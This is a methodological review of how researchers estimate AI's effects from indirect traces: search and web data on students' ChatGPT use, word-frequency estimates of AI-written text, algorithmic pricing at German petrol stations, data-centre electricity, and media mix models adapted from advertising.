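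Translating American exposure scores into other countries' job codes introduces errors, which tend to pull estimates towards zero. In Norway, 58% of the scored occupations have at least one inexact match. But the 30% gap among Norwegians aged 22 to 25 was estimated using the same scores, so poor matching cannot be the main reason the estimate for the wider age group is zero.

The choice of workers and dates matters much more. Danish data that stop in December 2024 could not have shown a gap like the one that opened in Norway the following spring. The source of the data matters too. In the United States, the payroll records and the household survey differ by 11 points over the same two years and with the same exposure scores, about as much as most of the countries differ from one another.

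Norway and the United States look more alike in selected occupations than in their national figures. The number of software developers in their twenties has fallen by about 18% in Norway after adjusting for population, and the number aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20% in the United States. Hernæs and Kostøl found no comparable fall across the most exposed fifth as a whole, which also contains office clerks and sales representatives. The end of the pandemic technology boom could also help explain the falls in both countries, since it would have hit young programmers hardest.

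## Estimating AI use from public traces

Job studies that rely on exposure scores cannot show the effect of each additional AI user. Estimating that effect requires data on use, which AI providers seldom publish by town, school or employer. Researchers therefore use traces that outsiders can observe: web searches and visits, the wording of published documents, sudden changes in how companies set prices, and the location of the data centres that run AI models.

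Errors in a trace carry over into the estimated effect. If a trace picks up only half of use in every place, the effect per user is estimated at twice its true size. If the trace is right on average but its random errors vary between places as much as real use does, a regression estimate will be only half the true effect. Errors linked to the outcome, as when a trace picks up a larger share of use in rich towns, can bias the estimate in either direction, and collecting more data does not reduce this bias.

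### Searches and website visits

Nick Huntington-Klein's *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* uses the summer drop in ChatGPT activity to estimate its use for schoolwork. Google Trends provides searches for "chatgpt" as a share of all Google searches in each US state and metropolitan area. Similarweb, which tracks web traffic, provides visits to the ChatGPT and OpenAI websites, but only for 15 states. In each of those states, the two measures rose and fell together, with a correlation of at least 0.939, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

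That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two series that grow quickly and dip in the holidays, as these did, will be highly correlated. The study compares places, so both sources must also show the same states having the deeper summer drops, and a correlation over time within each state cannot establish that.

Huntington-Klein measured the drop as a ratio, the "school bump":

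bump = average activity in term time ÷ average activity in summer

Summer runs from 16 June to 15 August, when nearly all schools are closed. Term time is January to April and mid-September to 19 December, and the calculation leaves out the remaining weeks. In 2023 and 2024, activity in term time was more than 50% higher than in summer. The regression is then

score = state level + year level + β × bump + error

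The most informative results use 75 different school tests, averaged by metropolitan area. The outcome is the percentage of high school students who met a test's standard. The table gives the estimates as the effect of a bump 50 percentage points higher, about one standard deviation, with 95% intervals. The last column adjusts for the number of college students in the area and for the education and ethnicity of its young people.

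| Subject | Students meeting the standard | Effect, in percentage points | Effect after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39% | +0.23 (−0.74 to +1.19) | +0.22 (−0.35 to +0.78) |
| English | 51% | +0.17 (−0.21 to +0.56) | +0.36 (−0.05 to +0.77) |
| Science | 43% | +0.63 (−0.50 to +1.76) | +0.47 (−0.14 to +1.08) |

All six estimates are close to zero, but the results for single grades are less consistent. After the adjustment, five of the twelve combinations of grade and subject are statistically significant, when chance alone should produce fewer than one. None of the five exceeds one percentage point for a 50-point rise in the bump. In English, the estimates are positive for grades 9, 10 and 12 but negative for grade 11, a pattern that is hard to explain as an effect of ChatGPT. States give different tests to different grades, so the margins of error for single grades are probably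 too narrow.

In the placebo test on younger pupils, every estimate for grades 3 to 6 is within 0.01 of zero, on a scale where the standard deviation is about 0.5. For grades 7 and 8, where some pupils may already have been using ChatGPT, the estimates lie between −0.011 and −0.015 and could easily be due to chance. These results count against uneven recovery from the pandemic as an explanation, but they are no evidence that the bump measures schoolwork, because the estimates would also be near zero if the bump measured nothing.

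For college-entrance exams, with only 102 observations, the effect of a 50-point rise in the bump could be anywhere from −0.13 to +0.12 standard deviations. Even an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, the median in randomised education trials, would usually go undetected.

The term-time bump in ChatGPT activity reflects the share of use that is for school rather than the amount, and the share can fall while the amount rises. Suppose people in a city make 300 visits a day in term time, 100 of them for schoolwork. In summer they make only the other 200, so the bump is 50%. If schoolwork visits then triple to 300 and other visits grow eightfold to 1,600, the bump shrinks to 19%, with 1,900 visits a day in term time and 1,600 in summer.

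Something like this happened in 2025, when the bump vanished from the search data, the web traffic and a separate check of app use. At the end of that school year, 84% of high school students reported using generative AI for schoolwork, according to College Board's *High School Student Use of AI Is Surging*, so the trace had stopped working within three years of ChatGPT's release. Huntington-Klein cites an analysis of ChatGPT messages in which personal use grew eightfold in a year while work use, including schoolwork, only tripled. With the growth rates in the example, activity would still be 19% higher in term time than in summer, so other changes in the seasonal pattern probably contributed to the bump's disappearance.

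Search data can also understate regular use, because someone new to ChatGPT types its name into Google, while a regular user opens the app. A city of regular users could therefore produce fewer searches than a city of beginners. Browsing records from household panels avoid this problem but miss phone use. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) counts a household as an adopter if anyone in it has ever opened the ChatGPT website on a home computer, because later use may move to a phone app or another chatbot. That rule makes sense for estimating when households first adopted ChatGPT, but it groups households that tried it once with those that use it daily.

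Even a perfect record of visits would not show why people began to use AI. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) points out that households choose when to adopt ChatGPT, for example when they need more information than usual. If their Google searches change then, the cause may be the new need rather than ChatGPT. The study adds a second comparison based on 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. OpenAI chose that date, so it did not depend on any household's needs.

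### From towns to students

Traces like these usually describe places, while parents and teachers want to know about students. Drawing conclusions about students from data about places can lead to serious errors, a problem known as the ecological fallacy. In the following example, AI lowers the score of every student who uses it by 5 points.

| | Share using AI | Average of non-users | Average of users | Town average |
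|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 20% | 60 | 55 | 59 |
| Town B | 60% | 70 | 65 | 67 |

In Town B, AI use is 40 percentage points higher and the average score is 8 points higher. A researcher who sees only the first and last columns would conclude that AI raises each user's score by 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 points. AI actually lowers it by 5 points. The estimate is wrong because students in Town B do better for other reasons, such as having richer parents.

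The town averages could just as easily show no effect of AI. If non-users in Town B averaged 62 and users 57, the town's average would be 0.4 × 62 + 0.6 × 57 = 59, the same as in Town A.

Huntington-Klein's regression gives each state its own baseline, which removes lasting differences between states. Its adjustments remove some differences between cities, but not those that nobody measured. A result near zero could also hide gains for some students and losses for others. Huntington-Klein checked the shares of students above the lowest level and at the highest level of each test and found no sizeable change in either, so AI is unlikely to have helped strong students while harming weak ones. But at every level of ability, some students may still have learned more from ChatGPT while others let it do their homework.

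### The AI-written share of a body of text

Text is a more direct trace than a web search because the AI's output is part of it. Judging single documents is unreliable, but researchers can estimate how much of a large collection AI wrote without deciding who wrote any particular piece. They treat the collection as a mixture. If α is the share of AI text, a word's frequency in the collection should be

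observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

and therefore

α = (observed − human) ÷ (AI − human)

Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 10,000 sentences written by people and 11 of every 10,000 written by AI. If it appears in 3 of every 10,000 sentences in a collection, then α, the share of sentences written by AI, is (3 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1) = 20%.

The same figures show why this method works for a large collection but not for a single document. Of every 3 sentences that contain the word, AI wrote 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 and people wrote 0.8, so taking the word as proof of AI would be wrong 27% of the time. Most AI sentences don't contain the word. But in a collection of a million sentences, about 300 would contain it, and chance variation in that number would move the estimate by only about 3 percentage points either way.

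In practice, researchers combine many words. They choose the α that makes the whole collection most probable, by maximising

sum over sentences of log[(1 − α) × probability if human + α × probability if AI]

Human frequencies come from documents written before ChatGPT. For AI frequencies, researchers have a language model write or rewrite similar documents.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied this method to documents from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated that, by the end of that period, AI accounted for about 18% of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial companies, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job postings.

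These figures are shares of text, but the announcement from the publisher, Cell Press, *AI wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024*, reports them as shares of documents. If AI wrote 24% of the text, it may have written 24% of the press releases in full, or half of the text in 48% of them. The method cannot distinguish between these cases.

The estimate also depends on the sample of AI text. If the word in the example appeared in only 6 of every 10,000 AI sentences, α would be 2 ÷ 5 = 40% instead of 20%. This is a serious problem because the models and instructions the writers used are unknown. Two teams applied mixture models to abstracts of computer science preprints from early 2024, and one estimated 18% and the other 35%.

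New models make the problem worse. Liang and colleagues found that growth in the AI share slowed in 2024. Most people inclined to use AI may already have been doing so, or newer models may have written text that looked less like the sample of AI text, and the word frequencies fit both explanations.

### Counting excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need sample AI text. It is based on excess mortality, the number of deaths in a pandemic beyond what earlier years would predict. For each word in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, the researchers used the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts containing the word, then compared the prediction with the actual share.

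*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), the paper's first version, found that "delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, which is less striking but more useful for estimating the extent of AI use. If people's own use of "potential" had not changed, AI must have been used to write or edit at least 4.5% of abstracts.

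Vocabulary seldom changes in this way for other reasons. The excess words during the pandemic were mostly about a subject, such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown", whereas those in 2024 were almost all style words, two thirds of them verbs. A new field of research would not make biologists everywhere write "crucial" and "showcasing". Two lists that shared no words, one of 222 rare words and one of ten common words, each gave an excess of 11 percentage points. The published version, which used data for all of 2024, put the share at 13.5% or more.

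This is a minimum, because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words, or edit one that would have contained them anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for the second gap. They started from the mixture equation, where the frequency of a word in AI-edited documents is unknown but cannot exceed 100%. Setting it to 100% gives

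AI share ≥ (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The new formula divides this 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word, which gives a minimum AI-edited share of 25%. The researchers searched for the set of words that gave the highest reliable minimum. With a large enough set, nearly every AI-edited paper contains at least one of the words, so the minimum should be close to the true share. In simulations with a known AI share, the method was never off by more than two percentage points.

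They applied it to 1.2 million open-access papers and estimated that AI had worked on some part of 19% of those published in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. The estimate for December 2025 was 89%. A paper counts even if AI polished only one paragraph. In random 255-word passages from that month's papers, the estimated share of passages that AI had worked on was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

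Estimates for 2024 differ enormously, partly because they count different things.

| Method | Texts | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | *Nature* group abstracts, September | Share of text | 9% |
| Mixture | Computer science preprint abstracts, September | Share of text | 23% |
| Excess words, Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Minimum share of abstracts | 13.5% |
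| Excess words, Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Share of abstracts | 31% |
| Excess words, Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | Share with AI in any part | 52% |

The two mixture estimates come from *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1.1 million papers. A researcher estimating the effect per unit of use has to choose one of these units, and the estimate could differ several-fold depending on the choice.

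All the estimates assume that AI hasn't changed how people themselves write, but people pick up AI's words, as podcast speakers did with "delve". The calculation is sensitive to this. The share of papers containing at least one word from a fixed list of 251 rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. If the rate among human writers had stayed at 83%, the AI share would be 0.12 ÷ 0.17 = 71%. If they had picked up enough of these words to raise it to 90%, the AI share would be 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 50%.

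Other writers now delete words that sound like AI, which hides their use of it. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which habit is stronger, but they expect both to matter less than direct editing by AI. That was surely true in 2023. By December 2025 their predictions extended three years past the data they were based on, so the 89% is less certain than the earlier figures. It is consistent with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing. Most papers have several authors, so the share of papers with some AI editing should be higher than the share of researchers who use it.

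Comparisons between countries need even more caution. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that researchers had used AI on 85% of 2025 papers from South Korea and 28% of those from Britain. Researchers who write in a second language have more reason to use AI. But native speakers may also be better at spotting and removing its odd phrases, as Kobak and colleagues suggested when they found a similar gap. If so, the difference in detectable words exaggerates the difference in use.

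Some researchers have related such traces to outcomes. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, used papers from three preprint collections and concluded that AI helps scientists produce more manuscripts. Selection can inflate this kind of estimate, because a scientist with several papers to finish has more reason to use AI. Detection can inflate it too. A detector has more chances to find AI text from someone who posts ten papers than from someone who posts one, so prolific authors will look more like AI users even if AI has no effect on output.

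### Price changes at German petrol stations

When AI makes decisions instead of writing text, its use may be detectable from the pattern of those decisions. Pricing software for petrol stations, for example, learns from past prices and sales which price earns the most. Trade publications suggest that it became widely available in Germany in 2017. Companies rarely disclose their pricing software (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*), but detailed records of German petrol prices are public.

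*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two members of the team, describes the method. The team tracked four aspects of each station's behaviour: how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each aspect, they tested every week as a possible turning point and kept the week that best divided the data into before and after. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of its four turning points fell within four weeks of each other.

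About 20% of stations passed this test. Some of these coincidences must be due to chance, because any series has a best-fitting turning point, even one in which nothing changed. But chance coincidences would be spread over the years, and most of the turning points fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

Stations that bought the software may have differed from the rest. A station that was losing money to a new rival, for instance, would have had a reason to try it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore used decisions made at the headquarters of each brand, which may help all its stations to pay for new technology whatever their local conditions. Those decisions are not public either, so the team inferred them from the share of a brand's stations that appeared to have adopted. In simplified form, the calculation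 is

effect of adoption = difference in margins between brands with high and low adoption ÷ difference in their adoption rates

Adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15% on average, according to Clark and Ershov's summary of the journal version. For a station that normally earns 8 cents a litre, that would be 1.2 cents more.

Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues had estimated a 28% increase in two-station markets where both stations adopted. The results suggest that the software weakened competition, perhaps because each station learned from using it that its rival would immediately match any price cut. Better demand prediction alone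 should also have raised margins at stations without rivals.

The researchers also found that in markets where every station had adopted, stations became quicker to match a rival's price cuts. That evidence is partly circular, because a quicker reaction to rivals was one of the four signs they used to identify adopters. But the stations did not become quicker to follow price rises, and the definition of an adopter does not explain this difference between cuts and rises.

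A pricing change made for another reason can be mistaken for AI use. New management in 2017 could have ordered more frequent price changes and higher margins, and the method would have attributed both to AI. This explanation is less likely, though still possible, because the change would have to raise margins only where rivals had made a similar change.

Misclassifying stations exaggerates the effect estimated by the headquarters method, because the method divides by the measured difference in adoption rates and wrong labels shrink that difference. If the test missed 30% of real adopters and wrongly included 5% of other stations, the measured difference would be 65% of the true one. A real effect of 10% would then appear as about 15% (10 ÷ 0.65). In a simple comparison of adopters with others, wrong labels shrink the estimate instead, because they make the two groups more alike.

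Price data also cannot show whether competing stations bought the same program. This matters to regulators because a single supplier that sets prices for all the stations in a town could coordinate those prices. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software in the industry, which would also show how many stations the test had misclassified.

### Electricity near data centres

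Location is the most indirect of these traces. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) studies how AI affects the American electricity grid. Companies do not disclose what each data centre is running at a given time, so the paper combines a map of data centres with the release dates of large models. It assumes that data centres linked to a company were training its model in the months before a release and answering users' requests in the months after. It then uses difference-in-differences to compare areas near those data centres with other areas.

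Fossil-fuel generators within 20 miles of the data centres produced an extra 6.3 megawatt-hours per hour two months before a release and an extra 5.2 two months after it. These are increases of 2–3% relative to the average generator's output of 218. The quality of the power supply also worsened after releases, by 0.38 on an index of outages and voltage problems. This is close to one standard deviation, and the researchers equate it with a rise from about one outage a year to between one and a half and two.

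Model releases may not reliably indicate when and where data centres use more electricity. Golden and colleagues could verify the training details of only four models. Data centres owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft also store files and run websites for thousands of other customers. Once a model is public, its owner can spread users' requests over many sites, and the next model may already be in training at the site under study.

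The assumption about training also weakens the pre-trend test, because the researchers count a gap that opens before a release as an effect of training. They report no sign of different earlier trends, but their test has one degree of freedom, so it can check only a single condition. Generation would also rise before each release in an area where warehouses, homes and data centres were all increasing in number.

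Placebo tests with random dates and places showed no effect. Random places differ from the places where technology companies build, so the tests do not rule out local growth as the cause. A better placebo would be data centres of similar size owned by companies with no AI models.

The most quoted result, that AI raised wholesale electricity prices by up to 25% in one part of the grid that serves the mid-Atlantic states and parts of the Midwest, should be set aside. The researchers did not observe this increase. They calculated it with the formula

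percentage change in price = percentage change in demand ÷ elasticity of supply

where the elasticity is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%. For the area in question they report an elasticity of 31.64. With that figure, a price rise of 25% would require demand to grow by about 800%, which is impossible. Either the elasticity or the price effect must be wrong.

After model releases, the power quality index improved by 0.12 where data centres had their own generators and worsened by 0.23 elsewhere. Golden and colleagues argue that the generators absorb sudden surges in demand from AI. That could explain why power quality did not get worse in those areas, but it is hard to see why it would improve, unless the areas differed in other ways. Only 87 of the facilities in the researchers' inventory had such generators.

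Researchers could answer most of these questions with data from electricity meters. A utility has to measure a large customer's power use to bill it, and hourly totals for each data centre would show when its load rose without disclosing anything about the people using AI. However, only the operator could separate AI from the data centre's other work.

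## Media mix models: what advertising measurement could lend

A company that advertises on television, on billboards and in search results in the same week has only one sales figure, from which it must work out how much each channel contributed. Advertisers do this with media mix models, which regress total sales on past advertising in each channel, allowing for delayed and diminishing effects. This requires weekly totals but no records of individuals. People also use several AI products at once, so a similar model might separate the products' effects on a social outcome such as exam scores.

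Marketers have used these models in various forms since the 1960s (Chan and Perry, *Challenges And Opportunities In Media Mix Modeling*, 2017). Later, web cookies, small files stored in a browser, let advertisers follow a person from one site to another and credit a purchase to the ads that person had seen. *Your MMM is Broken* (Dew, Padilla and Shchetkina, 2024) gives two reasons why advertisers have returned to aggregate data. Privacy laws and technical restrictions made tracking nearly impossible, and researchers had found that crediting sales to ads person by person was often badly wrong even when tracking worked. A complete record of the ads someone saw does not show whether that person would have bought the product anyway.

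*Integrated Marketing Attribution* (Bhat, Umare and colleagues, 2026), from the American home-improvement chain Lowe's, also reports that tracking now misses so much of a customer's path to a purchase that the results are biased. Google's Meridian and Meta's Robyn are free software for fitting media mix models. *A Synthetic Benchmark Dataset with Endogenous Marketing Spend* (2026) says an analyst can now estimate the return on every channel in an afternoon. But those estimates may be wrong, and much of the frankest criticism comes from Google's own researchers.

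### From spending to sales

Unlike a simple regression of sales on advertising, a media mix model allows for an ad to affect sales after the week it runs, and for the last dollar spent to sell less than the first.

To allow for delay, the model replaces each week's spending with a stock of advertising that builds up and fades:

stock this week = spending this week + α × stock last week

The fraction α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and a company spends 100 in one week and nothing afterwards, the weekly stock is 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, which adds up to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 200. *Bayesian Methods for Media Mix Modeling with Carryover and Shape Effects* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a weighted average of past spending, which for the same α gives 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, the same pattern in different units. The paper also describes a version for campaigns that take time to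 work, in which the effect peaks some weeks after the ad.

For diminishing returns, most current software uses the Hill curve, which comes from pharmacology:

Hill(stock) = stock^S ÷ (K^S + stock^S)

The curve rises from 0 towards 1. K is the stock at which it reaches one half, and S sets its shape. Each extra unit adds less than the one before if S is 1 or less, but if S is above 1 the curve is S-shaped, so small amounts of advertising have very little effect. Multiplying the curve by β, the most sales the channel could add, converts it into sales. The table shows the burst of 100 with K = 100, S = 1 and β = 60.

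| Week | Spending | Stock | Hill curve | Extra sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 0.33 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.5 | 0.11 | 7 |

Including later weeks, the burst adds about 76 sales. A burst of 200 would add 40 in its first week. Its stock would then fall to 100, so the following weeks would repeat the table and bring the total to about 116. Doubling the spending raises the extra sales by only about half.

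The whole model is

sales = baseline + sum over channels of β × Hill(stock) + effects of season, price and other controls + error

Once the analyst has estimated α, K, S and β for each channel, the model can predict sales with the actual spending and again with one channel's spending set to zero. The difference is that channel's estimated effect, and dividing it by the amount spent on the channel gives the return on ad spend. The second prediction, the counterfactual, often describes a situation that never occurred. As Chan and Perry point out, advertisers tend to keep their spending within a narrow range, so the data contain little information about what would happen at zero or at double the budget.

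The Hill curve makes this problem worse, because very different curves can look the same within the observed range. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, two curves almost coincide for spending between 0 and 1, but one levels off at 0.30 and the other at 0.39. The channel's maximum effect is therefore 30% higher under the second curve.

### Why regions help

Sun, Wang and colleagues, in *Geo-level Bayesian Hierarchical Media Mix Modeling* (2017), fit the model to regions instead of a whole country. Like most modern versions, theirs is Bayesian. The analyst first gives each parameter a prior, which is a probability distribution for its value before seeing the data, and the data then shift that distribution. In the regional version, each region has its own β for each channel, drawn from a shared distribution:

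β in a region ~ normal(average β, spread²)

The model estimates the average and spread of the regions' responses together with its other parameters. If regions respond similarly, the spread is small, and the estimate for a region with noisy data moves close to the average. If they respond differently, each region's estimate depends more on its own data. The model assumes that delay and saturation work the same way in every region, and it uses spending and sales per person so that a city and a small town are comparable.

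Splitting national data by region provides many more observations. Google's *Amount of data needed* describes a national model with 12 channels, six controls and eight parameters for changes over time, a total of 26 parameters before counting those for delay and saturation. Two years of weekly data provide only four observations per parameter, which Google considers too few. Three years of weekly data from 105 regions provide 16,380 observations. A version of the model with more time parameters would then have between 8 and 74 observations per parameter, depending on how much the regions have in common. Observations from neighbouring weeks and regions are not independent, so they contain far less information than 16,380 independent observations would.

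Regional data also cover a wider range of spending, because a company whose national spending hardly changes may still spend heavily in one region and lightly in another. Sun and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with one channel, five regions and two years of weekly figures. The national model overestimated the return on advertising by 133% on average, and the regional model by 2%. When average spending also differed between regions, the errors were 357% and 1%. The test conditions were favorable, because the fitted model had the same form as the process that generated the data, and the controls captured underlying demand perfectly.

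The benefit depends on real regional figures. Sun and colleagues also tested a case where one of three channels had only a national total, which was divided among regions by population. The model then overestimated the return on that channel by 129%, almost as badly as a national model. Studying AI by dividing a company's national user count among regions would have the same problem.

### Too few weeks, and channels that move together

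Advertisers often have only national data, which provide 156 weekly observations over three years. Chan and Perry note that a model may have to cover 20 or more channels with three or four parameters each, or 60 to 80 parameters in total. Their rule of thumb for a stable regression is seven to ten observations per parameter. Collecting that much data would take 8 to 15 years, and prices, competitors and customers would change in that time. Jin and colleagues simulated three channels and found that two years of weekly data underestimated the effects by 18% to 40%. Sixty years of simulated data reduced the errors to about 10% or less.

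Advertisers also tend to raise spending on several channels together, for instance when they launch a product. Suppose a company always spends the same amount on television as on search ads. A model in which each unit of television spending adds 5 sales and each unit of search spending adds 5 makes the same predictions as one in which television adds 9 and search adds 1. The company cannot tell from its data which model is right, and more years of the same spending pattern would not help.

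When two channels are closely but not perfectly correlated, a linear regression can separate their effects, but with much wider margins of error. A correlation of r multiplies the standard error of each estimate by 1 ÷ √(1 − r²).

| Correlation between two channels | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 |

A correlation of 0.95 multiplies the standard error by 1 ÷ √(1 − 0.95²) = 1 ÷ √0.0975 ≈ 3.2. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 3 would be clearly above zero, but with a standard error of 9.6 it could easily be chance. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so the analyst would need about ten times as much data to make up for the correlation.

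The combined effect of the two channels is still easy to estimate, so Google's *Perform an exploratory data analysis* suggests merging channels that are highly correlated, though the advertiser then no longer learns which of them works. *Hierarchical Clustering As a Solution to Multicollinearity* (2023), a paper from Airbnb, proposes grouping regions whose spending moves together and fitting the model to the groups. It reports that this makes the channels easier to separate, but the method can work only if the company's mix of channels changed differently in different places.

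### Spending that follows demand

Companies advertise cold medicine when people have colds. Sales would rise in those weeks even without advertising, and a model without data on demand will attribute the increase to the ads. Chan and Perry think this may be the largest obstacle to valid estimates.

Suppose each one-point rise in underlying demand directly adds 10 sales and leads the company to spend 2 more units on ads, and each unit of advertising adds 1 sale. Sales then rise by 10 + 2 = 12 whenever spending rises by 2, so advertising appears to add 6 sales per unit, six times its true effect. Controlling for the season helps with the predictable part of demand, but it misses unpredictable changes such as a bad flu year.

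A better control for search ads is the number of relevant searches. Google's *Paid search data* recommends including it because people who look up a product are already interested in it and their searches trigger the ads. But the same control can distort the estimate for another channel. If a television campaign makes people search for the product, holding the number of searches fixed removes part of the campaign's effect. A model should include confounders, which influence both the advertising and the sales, and leave out mediators, through which the advertising influences sales. Google's documentation on control variables notes that the number of searches can be a confounder for one channel and a mediator for another.

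Regional data reduce this bias but do not remove it. When Sun and colleagues gave the models a measure of demand that had a correlation of 0.8 with actual demand, the national model overestimated the return by 263% and the regional model by 140%. With a perfect measure of demand, the regional model was off by only 2%.

Many tests of media mix models have made them look better than they are. According to *A Synthetic Benchmark Dataset with Endogenous Marketing Spend*, earlier simulated datasets used spending that was random or followed a fixed schedule. Real companies revise budgets every quarter in response to sales, plan campaigns around promotions, and use bidding software that spends more when recent results are good, so a method could pass the earlier tests and still fail at one.

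### Priors and the choice of model

A Bayesian model always gives an answer, even if the data contain almost no information. Suppose an analyst's prior for a channel's return is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the data alone would give an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 3. If both distributions are normal, the model weights each by one over its variance:

(2 × 1 + 0 × 1/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 1.8

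The data indicated no effect, but the estimate is 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.95. Someone who saw only this estimate would think the data had confirmed a healthy return.

Google's *Getting MCMC convergence* warns that estimates are most likely to stay close to the prior for small channels and channels that hardly vary. Meridian's default prior puts 80% of the probability between 0.5 and 6.0, according to PPC Land's *explaining meridian*. An analyst who keeps that default for a channel with little data will get an estimate close to it. In Jin and colleagues' simulations with two years of data, changing only the prior on β moved the estimate for one channel from 26% too low to 5% too low. They caution that the second prior was better only for that example. Priors are useful when they are based on real knowledge, such as the result of an earlier regional experiment, but readers need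 to see the prior next to the result to tell whether the result reflects the data or mostly repeats the prior.

Choosing the model that best predicts sales does not solve the problem either. Chan and Perry fitted five plausible models to several years of weekly US data from one advertiser. The models differed in details such as how they measured seasonality and whether they included a time trend. Each explained 98% or 99% of the variation in sales, but their predictions for other advertising budgets differed by up to 50%. Their recommended spending on the company's largest channel also differed.

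Chen and Lim (2026), in *When Predictive Fit Misleads*, tested the same problem on simulated data, where they knew the true returns. A model that left out delay and saturation predicted sales better than the correct model, because its time trend imitated the slow build-up of advertising. It overestimated the return on all four channels by 172% to 241%. The correct model's estimates were closer, but still two to three times the true values. In another 320 datasets, where the candidate models differed only in their saturation curves, choosing the best-fitting model identified the most accurate one less often than choosing at random would have.

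### Replacing channels with AI products

All these applications measure sales. To estimate a social effect of AI, a researcher would have to change what goes into the model.

| Advertising | AI |
|---|---|
| Channel, such as television or search ads | Product or type of use, such as companion apps or homework help |
| Spending by region and week | Hours or messages per head by region and week |
| Sales | A social outcome, such as calls to a crisis line |
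| Season, price, competitors | School terms, unemployment, other local conditions |

The regression would be

outcome = region level + week level + sum over products of β × Hill(stock of use) + controls + error

There is a good case for trying media mix models on AI use. The students in Strömberg and colleagues' study used at least five AI tools, and a tutoring program may have the opposite effect to a companion app. A single figure for "AI use" would average the two and might show no effect. We can learn little about the other products from a ban on one, like Italy's.

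Many effects of AI should also take time to appear. A student who lets a chatbot do their homework in October may not suffer until an exam in June, and a comparison of use and scores in the same month would miss it. Saturation matters too, since ten minutes a day with a chatbot may be harmless or helpful while three hours are not. Media mix models account for both delays and saturation using totals like those that Stein and colleagues want governments to request. AI has one advantage over advertising, because every region's use of ChatGPT was zero before November 2022, whereas advertisers rarely have data from a period when they spent nothing on a large channel.

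### Use that nobody sets

The mathematics of media mix models is easy to apply to AI use, but the data lack the variation that advertisers can create. An advertiser can halve its television spending in Ohio for a month to see what happens. Nobody sets the amount of AI use in Ohio, and it has mostly risen. If AI use rises by one unit every week while crisis calls rise by two a week for unrelated reasons, a national model can attribute the whole increase in calls to AI, and more data of the same kind will not reveal the mistake.

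Week levels remove any trend that all regions share, along with everything a national usage figure could contribute. The estimate therefore depends entirely on whether the outcome changed more in regions where use grew faster. Difference-in-differences makes the same comparison and needs the same assumption of parallel trends. The media mix model describes delay and saturation more realistically, but it does not provide a new way to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

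People may also turn to AI because of the problem being studied, much as companies advertise cold medicine when people have colds. Suppose each hour of using a chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.1 points, and people use it for two hours for every point of loneliness they would have without it.

| | Loneliness without the chatbot | Hours of use | Observed loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 10 | 20 | 8 |
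| Region B | 20 | 40 | 16 |

Region B has 20 more hours of use and 8 more points of loneliness, so each hour appears to add 0.4 points, even though the chatbot actually reduces loneliness. In advertising, the equivalent bias usually makes ads look more effective than they are, but with AI it can reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

Advertisers can partly correct for demand by counting searches. A researcher studying loneliness could likewise control for searches about loneliness or counselling, but people who ask a chatbot may stop searching, so the control may itself be partly a result of AI use. Standard priors are also a problem. Google's *Introduction to Priors* recommends distributions that allow only positive returns, which is reasonable for ads because they seldom reduce sales. With AI, the main question is often whether the effect is positive or negative, so the prior has to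 allow both.

### Products that change and effects that last

AI products also change more than television does. Suppose use in a region rises from 100 to 200 to 300 over three years, and its effect on some outcome is 10, then 16, then 18. Returns may be diminishing, or the effect per unit of use may have fallen from 0.10 to 0.08 to 0.06 as the product changed. Both explanations fit the data exactly. If use fell back to 100, the effect would be 10 under the first explanation and 6 under the second.

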